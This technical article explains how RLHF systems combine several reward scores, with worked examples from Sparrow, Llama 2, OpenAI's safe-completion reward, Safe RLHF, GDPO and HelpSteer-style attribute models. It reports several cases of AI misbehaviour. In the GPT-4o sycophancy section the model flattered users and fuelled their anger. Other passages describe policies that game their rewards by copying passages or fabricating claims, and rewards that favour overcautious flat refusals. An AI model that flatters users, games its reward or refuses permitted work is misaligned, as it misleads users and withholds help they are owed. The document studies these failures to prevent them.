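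Suppose reply A breaks one rule, scoring 0.01 on that rule and 0.99 on each of the other 22. Its preference score is 1 above average. Reply B scores 0.99 on every rule and has an average preference score. For A, the sigmoid is 0.731 and the geometric mean is 0.811, so their product is 0.593. For B, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.99, so their product is 0.495. Sparrow would send A, although its classifier assigns a 99% probability that A breaks a rule.

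The 23rd root is responsible for this result, as a comparison with other ways of combining the rule scores shows.

| How the rule scores are combined | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.693 | 0.495 |
| Geometric mean (Sparrow) | 0.593 | 0.495 |
| Lowest score only | 0.007 | 0.495 |
| Plain product | 0.006 | 0.397 |

A plain product would rule A out, but it can also give a harmless response a very low score. If the classifier is only 90% sure that the response follows each of the 23 rules, the product is 0.09, while the geometric mean is 0.9. However, each new rule reduces the effect of the others on the geometric mean. With 100 rules, A's single violation would lower the geometric mean only to 0.946.

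Against an average reply like B, A wins whenever its preference lead exceeds about 0.45, which corresponds to raters choosing A 61% of the time. A needs a larger lead when B is better. Once B's preference score is about 1.5 above average, no lead is enough, because the sigmoid can't exceed 1, which limits A's total to 0.811. So Sparrow's formula reliably rejects a clear violation only when a good alternative exists, which is more likely with eight samples than with two.

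The formula also gives all 23 rules the same weight. A threat lowers the total as much as an off-topic response does, if the classifier is equally sure of both. Because each rule has its own score, DeepMind's researchers could have weighted the rules differently, but they didn't. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* says that varying the rewards and the training data was under-explored in Sparrow, and suggests that later systems should let developers adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training.

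### How Sparrow's training reward works

For training, Sparrow adds the scores instead of multiplying them:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \tilde{R}_{\text{pr}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - \big(\beta T + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}\big)$$

The tilde stands for whitening, which rescales a score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, here with a running average over recent responses. Preference scores can range over several units while rule scores lie between 0 and 1, so without whitening the preference scores would probably dominate. T is the number of tokens in the response, and β is a small penalty per token that encourages short answers. The last term subtracts a large penalty γ if the response has the wrong format.

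This reward applies only to Sparrow's replies. During training, the same policy also writes the user's messages and the search queries, which lets it practise on longer conversations. User messages and search queries receive a preference score but no rule score. A query receives its score before the search results come back, so the policy gets no direct credit for a query that leads to a better answer.

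Whitening each rule separately makes some violations much more expensive than others. Suppose the classifier gives 0.99 to almost every response that follows a rule and 0.01 to almost every response that breaks it. If the policy breaks the rule in a fraction p of responses, the gap between following and breaking it after whitening is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The gap is 4.6 for a rule that the policy breaks in 5% of responses and 32 for a rule that it breaks in 0.1%. Dividing by the 23 rules gives penalties of 0.20 and 1.38. If preference scores have a standard deviation of 1, reply A's lead of 1 outweighs a violation of the first rule but not a violation of the second.

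However, the paper's text and formula differ on whether DeepMind's researchers did this. The formula whitens each rule score and then averages the results. The text describes the rule reward as the mean of all the rule scores and says the researchers normalised the preference and rule models' outputs independently before adding them, which suggests averaging first. The table compares the two orders for a policy that breaks each of 22 rules in 5% of responses and one other rule in 0.1%, assuming that violations of different rules are independent.

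| | Whiten, then average | Average, then whiten |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking a common rule | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Cost of breaking the rare rule | 1.38 | 0.98 |

Averaging the scores before whitening them gives every violation the same penalty. It also makes the penalty for common violations nearly five times as large, because the averaged score varies little between responses and whitening magnifies that variation. Anyone rebuilding Sparrow would have to choose between two rewards that could produce noticeably different policies.

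If the formula is right, the reward also changes as the policy learns to follow the rules. When the policy's violations of a rule fall from 5% to 1%, the penalty for each remaining violation rises from 0.20 to 0.44. This is useful up to a point, but if the policy stops breaking a rule altogether, only small fluctuations in the classifier's score are left, and whitening would scale those up to the size of another rule's real violations.

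### Switching between safety and helpfulness

Meta avoided adding its two main scores in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open language models, describes separate safety and helpfulness reward models, each with scores between 0 and 1, and a rule for deciding which of them supplies the reward:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as sensitive, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

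R_s is the safety score and R_h is the helpfulness score. Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The training code then applies the logit function, which reverses the sigmoid, and whitens the result. Meta found whitening important for stability and for keeping the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. If the rewards doubled and the penalty stayed the same, the penalty would have half as much influence.

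With a switch, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score below the threshold. Suppose a response to an ordinary prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. The reward before whitening is 2.2 if its safety score is 0.16, but drops to −1.8 if its safety score is 0.14. The safety model could easily be off by 0.02.

Meta chose a threshold of 0.15 after measuring its effect on a test set. About 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. If the same rates held for untagged prompts, 45% of unsafe responses to them would be scored on helpfulness alone. More of these would fall below a higher threshold, but the safety score would also be applied to more harmless responses.

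For tagged prompts, helpfulness has no effect on the reward. A flat refusal with a safety score of 0.98 earns a higher reward than a careful, useful answer with 0.95, so the formula encourages the overcaution that Anthropic had seen in its own policy. The switch can also reward a very unhelpful response for being less safe. If the helpfulness score is 0.05, lowering the safety score from 0.20 to 0.14 raises R_c from 0.05 to 0.14, although training would be unlikely to push the policy toward responses this poor on both scores.

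Human evaluators who compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on helpfulness preferred Llama 2 for 36% of prompts and rated 31.5% as ties. That result reflects all of Meta's training, so it doesn't show how much the switch contributed.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Multiplying the scores also prevents a high score from making up for a low one, but without a sudden jump in the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to replace training that taught the model either to comply with a request or to refuse it. In the paper's example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused an openly dangerous request about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but answered fully when the prompt asked for the same details in neutral, technical language.

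Their method scores the response itself. A safety model gives it a score s from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness model gives it a score h from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. Because there is only one safety score and no root, a very low safety score reduces the reward proportionally, unlike in Sparrow's formula. But in the middle of the range, higher helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. A borderline response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 gets a reward of 0.54, more than a fully safe response with h = 0.5.

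Yuan and colleagues count indirect help as helpfulness, such as explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative, so a refusal that directs the user to a licensed professional can earn a good reward. If helpfulness meant only doing what the user asked, a refusal would have h near 0 and earn about as little as a dangerous answer, so training would barely favor the refusal.

They tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with the older refusal training and one with the new method. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts and rated the new method's answers slightly safer and much more helpful.

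| | Refusal training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The new method also reduced the number of clearly unsafe responses by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated the two versions equally safe and the new one about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

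However, the automated results for helpfulness partly follow from the grading scale, which gave every flat refusal the lowest score and gave points for safety advice and alternatives. Yuan and colleagues also changed more than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the new version on examples of direct answers, limited answers and refusals with alternatives. The experiment supports the method as a whole, but testing the effect of multiplying the scores would require a comparison with a version that used the same examples and a weighted sum.

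### Making a sum behave like "and"

A reward can also be computed as a sum but behave like a product. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) first define a good response as one that people would prefer to a reference response. For harmlessness, the reference can be a reply such as "I can't answer that." Under the Bradley-Terry model, response y to prompt x is good with probability σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the scores of y and the reference.

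They then ask what reward would make the policy favour responses in proportion to this probability. With a KL penalty of strength γ, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(u/γ), where u is the reward. If u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves the probability itself, raised to the power 1/γ. For several qualities, the reward becomes

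$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. The sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect, provided that judgements of the different qualities are independent given the prompt and response. This assumption could fail if, for example, raters who like an answer's tone also tend to rate it as safer.

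In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the reference with a probability of 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so an ordinary sum ranks them equally. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favors the response that is good on both, by a factor of 1.8 when γ is 1.

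The transformation also limits the value of very high scores. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With γ at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to be accurate about such small differences, so reducing their effect also reduces what the policy can gain by exploiting the model's errors.

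They trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness models on Anthropic's comparisons, then optimised a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with either the transformed sum or the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n selection with up to 191 samples.

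The transformed sum did better even when the policy had moved only a little from the starting model and had little room for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage mainly to the "and" effect. With more training, the policy trained on raw scores got worse and the gap widened. In separate single-score experiments, the transformation also reduced two known shortcuts, putting answers into lists and telling users to consult a professional. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so a bias in that data could have affected both training and evaluation.

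The transformed sum has no weights, but developers still have to choose the references. With a higher reference for helpfulness, training continues to improve helpfulness for longer before the gains level off. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the starting model's 75th percentile and the harmlessness reference at its median, because the best ordinary sum had given helpfulness slightly more weight. The reference also has to suit each prompt. When they used a reference of 0 for every prompt, the policy did worse than with raw scores.

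Sparrow's formula for choosing responses is closely related. Its logarithm is

$$\log \sigma\big(R_{\text{pr}} - \bar{R}_{\text{pr}}\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log R_{\text{rule}_i}$$

This would match Wang and colleagues' sum if each rule had the same weight as the preference score instead of 1/23 of it. The formula would then be the plain product in the earlier table, which gives 0.006 for reply A and 0.397 for reply B.

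### Limiting harm with a weight that adjusts itself

Developers may find it easier to say how much harm they will accept than how much helpfulness would make up for it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treat the limit on harm as a constraint. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe using a list of 14 kinds of harm. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, learned from the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels.

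A limit needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores don't have. The cost model's zero comes from the safe and unsafe labels. Its loss function treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of 0 and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and those of safe responses below it.

The ideal constraint would keep the cost of every response at or below 0, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. Dai and colleagues therefore constrain the average:

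$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

J_R is the policy's average reward, and J_C is its average cost plus a constant d that sets how strict the limit is. They solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that changes during training:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

At any moment, this is an ordinary weighted sum in which the policy earns its reward minus λ times its cost. The difference is that training sets the weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also read images, describes a similar procedure with the update

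$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

where α is a learning rate. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J_C is 0.5, λ rises to 1.05. If the policy then becomes safer than the limit requires, J_C turns negative and λ falls. The procedure also divides the loss terms by 1 + λ, which keeps the size of the updates under control. At λ = 1, reward and cost each have half the weight, and at λ = 4 the cost has four fifths of it.

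A self-adjusting weight could avoid the overcaution that Anthropic encountered, because it eases the pressure to be harmless once the policy meets the limit. In an early test in *BeaverTails* (2023), the paper on the method's dataset, training lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's predicted costs and raised its predicted rewards. Dai and colleagues then ran three rounds of data collection and training on the same kind of model, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful. The researchers also report a better balance than with a fixed weighting of the two scores.

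A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce rare but seriously harmful responses. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the policy meets the limit. Setting d to 0.5 would raise J_C to 0.1, so the policy would exceed the limit, but a larger d also makes the policy more cautious everywhere. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the limit on the average. HC-RLHF requires the policy to meet its safety limit with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

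Constraints can also address overoptimisation, as Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that developers using this method first look for the proxy point, the reward at which true quality starts to fall. They then train the policy to reach that reward while staying close to the starting model, using Lagrange multipliers to adjust how much each score counts. A score that has reached its target no longer has to rise, so training is less likely to push the policy to exploit that score's errors.

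Finding the proxy point takes the most work. The 2025 paper trained policies without a KL penalty, compared their scores with those of a reference model over several runs, and kept the lowest proxy point. Wang and colleagues also note that Moskovitz and colleagues' method needs access to true quality to find its thresholds. Getting that access usually requires new human comparisons.

### Normalising before or after the sum

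The order of whitening and averaging, which is unclear for Sparrow, also matters in current training methods. Many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the response's advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

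When there are several rewards, they are usually added up and the total is then normalised within each group of responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this discards information. Suppose a response can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and each group contains two responses. If the totals in a group are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Training therefore pushes the policy just as hard towards a response that earned one point as towards one that earned both.

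Their alternative, also called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

| Totals in the group | Advantages if summed first | Advantages if normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A final normalisation over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. It scales every group equally, so it preserves the difference between them.

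Normalising first also makes the weights more meaningful. If one reward ranges from −3 to 3 and another from 0 to 1, the wider one can dominate the total even when both have a weight of 1. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music notation into computer programs, gives this as a reason for using GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search system.

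Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on several tasks. In one, they trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools correctly and in the right format. GDPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate totals of 1 and 2, but the smaller model never learned the format when trained that way.

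In another task, three models learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so the claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO overstates its advantage in accuracy. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, GDPO mostly limited the loss of accuracy caused by the length reward. The smallest model solved 29.8% of the problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO with summed rewards and 29.4% after GDPO. Its share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

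GDPO still loses some information. If two responses score 0.90 and 0.91 on some reward, their advantages for that reward are −0.71 and 0.71, exactly as if they had scored 0 and 1. This can't happen with pass-or-fail checks, but with a learned score, a meaningless difference could produce as strong a training signal as a large one. In one of the paper's own examples, three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel when both rewards have the same weight, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give the responses non-zero advantages.

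Better normalisation also didn't make the weights a reliable way to set priorities. In the mathematics task, keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and the models learned to keep answers short first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to a half changed the share of overlong AIME answers by about one percentage point or less, and only a cut to a quarter had a clear effect.

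Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the same model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. Overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, this condition is the same as multiplying them, so here too a product kept an easy score from making up for a failure on a harder one.

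### How a new signal changed GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and the relative weights of these signals affect how the models behave.

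The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI had tested this change separately from others involving memory and newer data, and each had looked like an improvement. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

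An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, and user feedback scores it 1.5 points above. If user feedback has 20% of the total weight, the honest reply leads by 0.5 points. If it has 50%, the flattering reply leads by 0.25. Above 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards flattery.

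OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or the formula, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. The account also doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, a test that would show how much of the change came from user feedback and how much from the other updates.

The problem was also hard to see before release. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the other results. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a bias with the new reward signal and was poorly suited to detecting the harm.

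OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. Limiting sycophancy the way Dai and colleagues limit harm would also require such a test, because a formula for combining scores cannot protect a quality that none of the scores measures.

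## Reward models that predict several quality ratings

An attribute reward model predicts several ratings of a response at once, such as how correct and how wordy it is. Annotators rate each quality on a scale, and the model learns to predict their ratings. Sparrow's rule reward model also returns several numbers, but each is the probability that a dialogue followed a particular rule.

### Learning from ratings

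Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia published *HelpSteer* (2023), with 37,000 samples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They hoped that these ratings would keep reward models from learning to favour long answers that don't help.

A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published *HelpSteer2*, a smaller dataset with more careful ratings. It contains 10,681 prompts, each with two responses, and every response is rated from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers left out prompts that contained code or were not in English, because they did not expect their annotators to be able to judge the answers. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

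They measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final dataset | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
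| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The improvement comes partly from clearer guidelines and partly from selection. The team kept only the three most similar sets of ratings for each response, dropped annotators who often disagreed with the others, and removed about 10% of the samples because the remaining raters differed too much on helpfulness. Overall, they discarded about half the annotations. The final figures therefore show how consistent the dataset is but overstate how much people agree about helpfulness. If some of the discarded ratings came from people who wanted different things from an answer, the reward model is not trained on their preferences.

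The correlations show that the five ratings partly overlap. Correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.94 squared), so those two ratings measure nearly the same thing. Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness, which is good for training because it means these annotators did not treat longer responses as more helpful.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces five numbers. Training minimises the squared error between the predictions and the ratings:

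$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat{r}_k - r_k)^2$$

Suppose annotators rate a response 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2, in the order of the table, and the model predicts 2.5, 3, 4, 2 and 3. Correctness and verbosity each contribute 1 to the loss of 2.25, so training mostly raises the predicted correctness and lowers the predicted verbosity.

Ratings also show how much better one response is than another. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that when ratings are converted into comparisons, a pair rated 1 and 5 becomes the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. And ratings mean the same thing for every prompt, whereas a response with a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response with a score of 2 on another. However, annotators have to agree on what each rating means.

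A reward model that predicts five quality ratings still needs good training data to be accurate. On RewardBench, Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% after training on the first HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. Both datasets rate the same five attributes, but HelpSteer2 has several raters per response instead of one, and its responses are stronger.

### Reading and reweighting the ratings

To train a policy, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined three of the predicted ratings into one reward, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. They gave complexity and verbosity no weight.

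| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Correctness | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Coherence | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Complexity | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Verbosity | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Weighted sum | 6.51 | 5.70 |

A single-score reward model could score A above B, but the separate ratings also show that B is longer and contains more errors. A developer who wanted fuller answers, say for a tutorial, could give verbosity a weight of 0.5, and B would then win by 7.25 to 7.21. Changing a single-score model in this way would require new comparisons. But an adjustable weight is also dangerous, because here it lets B's extra length outweigh its errors.

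The researchers chose the weights that best separated better from worse responses in RewardBench, so that benchmark is no longer an independent test of the weighted sum. They then used the weighted sum as the reward to train a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 7.96 to 8.13, and its answers stayed about the same length. Accuracy on the TruthfulQA test fell from 60% to 56%, although correctness had the largest weight in the reward. The researchers suspect this happened because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions like those in the test. Training lasted only 64 steps and the team used MT-Bench to help choose which version of the policy to keep, so the stable length is weak evidence about how harder optimisation would affect length.

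The same paper also uses the ratings without weights. In its method, SteerLM 2.0, the policy learns to write responses with stated ratings, and the developer then asks for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 on complexity and verbosity. This lets the developer ask for medium length, which a weighted sum can't do because any nonzero weight on verbosity always favors either longer or shorter responses. The SteerLM 2.0 policy had the best MT-Bench score, 8.28, but did worse than the PPO policy on AlpacaEval, another automated test of helpfulness.

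### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights can suit one prompt and not another. For example, safety matters much more when someone asks about explosives than when they ask for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to set the weights for each prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings taken from eight datasets. Five of the ratings come from HelpSteer, and the others include honesty and truthfulness as rated by GPT-4, whether a response is safe, and the style and readability of code.

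The datasets used different scales, so the researchers converted every rating to a value between 0 and 1. Each response has ratings from only one dataset, so the loss includes only the outputs for those ratings. When two datasets rate the same quality, such as helpfulness, ArmoRM has a separate output for each, because people gave one set of ratings and GPT-4 gave the other, following different instructions.

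ArmoRM started as an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model. The researchers froze it and trained only a new last layer, which took so little computation that they used a CPU. All 19 ratings are therefore computed from features that the network had already learned from comparisons. If those features do not distinguish false claims from true ones, the new layer cannot do so either.

The combined score for a response y to a prompt x is

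$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)\big)$$

where r_i is a rating, r_verb is HelpSteer's verbosity rating and g_i is the weight from the small network, which reads only the prompt. The weights can't be negative and sum to 1. This network learned from about a million comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty.

The term with λ_i corrects for verbosity. Most of the 19 ratings tend to be higher for wordier responses, and the weights can't subtract this effect because they can't be negative. The researchers therefore set each λ_i so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, one of their datasets. If a rating varies as much as verbosity does and the two have a correlation of 0.5, λ_i is 0.5. This is exact for ordinary correlation, but the researchers used rank correlation. With a λ_i of 0.5, a response rated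 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity has a corrected helpfulness rating of 0.35, which is lower than the 0.45 for a response rated 0.7 and 0.5.

The correction works only on average and only for text like UltraFeedback's. A policy in training could still learn to produce a kind of long answer for which the penalty is too small. The correction also penalizes useful length, because a correlation doesn't distinguish thorough answers from padded ones.

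ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. The improvement over the Bradley-Terry model may not come from the ratings, because ArmoRM also learned from the million comparisons. The researchers could have tested this by training one new output on the same comparisons. They present the design as a way to prevent reward hacking, but they did not train a policy against ArmoRM.

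ArmoRM gives developers less direct control than Nvidia's fixed weights. Developers can read the weights for any prompt, but those weights are learned from comparisons, and the final score is again a prediction of which response people will choose. Other researchers have used ArmoRM's individual ratings instead of its final score. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses the helpfulness and honesty outputs as independent scorers. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on equal mixtures of two outputs, then evaluates them on outputs not used in training.

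Readable outputs also don't explain how the network arrives at them. *reward-lens* (2026) finds the layer where the difference in score between a good and a bad response reaches half its final size. In a single-score model similar in size to ArmoRM, this happens about 90% of the way through the network, whatever quality separates the responses. In ArmoRM, it happens earlier on average and varies widely from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights, but the two models were also trained on different data.

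### Scoring parts of an answer

A rating for a whole response, like a single score, doesn't show which sentence was at fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the faulty passages and trained three separate reward models on the marks. One checks every part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Another checks every sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. During training, each score arrives at the end of the text that it covers, so the reward at token t is

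$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\, R_k(\text{segment ending at } t) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where R_k is zero if no segment of type k ends there. The relevance and factuality models give +1 or −1, and the weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy answers incorrectly that it takes longer, then adds correctly that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, and the second gets 0.3 and 0.5. These separate scores penalize the false sentence and reward the true one, whereas a single score of −0.35 would have penalized both. But the rewards are added together, so with another 0.3 for completeness, the whole answer gets 0.9 despite being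 wrong about the question. A policy can therefore make up for a false sentence by writing more true ones.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to answer ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. They compared it with a policy trained the usual way, on people's choices between whole answers. Annotation took about six minutes per question for either method. In 200 test answers, the policy with three rewards made fewer errors of fact and relevance. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest.

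The overall comparison was closer. Annotators preferred the new method's answer in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the ordinary method's in 24.5% (49 answers), a difference that could easily be chance. The single-score reward model was also a weak baseline, since it predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model, which also learned from pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge one kind of error more consistently than overall quality, as DeepMind found with specific and general rules.

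A second experiment trained GPT-2 only to be less toxic, which separates the benefit of scoring parts of a text from the benefit of having several scores. One policy received a toxicity score for the whole text, and the other received a score after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. Both scores came from the same detector. On average, the toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the first reward and to 0.081 with the second, so scoring each sentence can help even when there is only one quality to score. However, the detector also measured the results, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid what the detector flags rather than toxicity itself.

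### Rewards that compete

In the question-answering experiment, which used three rewards, the relevance reward rose for the first 250 training steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell and then recovered. An answer that includes more of the source passages is more likely to be complete but also more likely to contain something irrelevant. Changing only the weight on relevance shifted the balance between relevance and completeness in the policy's answers.

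| Weight on relevance | Average length | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

These scores come from the reward models, but Wu and colleagues also read 30 examples and found the same pattern in 24. The weights controlled the answers much more effectively here than in Liu and colleagues' mathematics task, perhaps because no answer could fully satisfy all three rewards.

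With only the relevance model removed, the policy copied large parts of the passages. Its answers grew from an average length of 102 to 179, and the completeness score nearly tripled. With only the factuality model removed, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up, and the share of sentences judged factual dropped from 82.5% to 64.0%. In each case the policy exploited the remaining rewards, which suggests that a second score can limit hacking of the first if the obvious way to exploit one lowers the other.

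### One network with both kinds of output

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked a proxy reward against a reference reward, which none of the studies above did. They also studied how to use ratings when there are few of them. Comparisons are plentiful, but ratings come either from expensive annotation, as in HelpSteer2, or from language models, whose biases the reward model may inherit.

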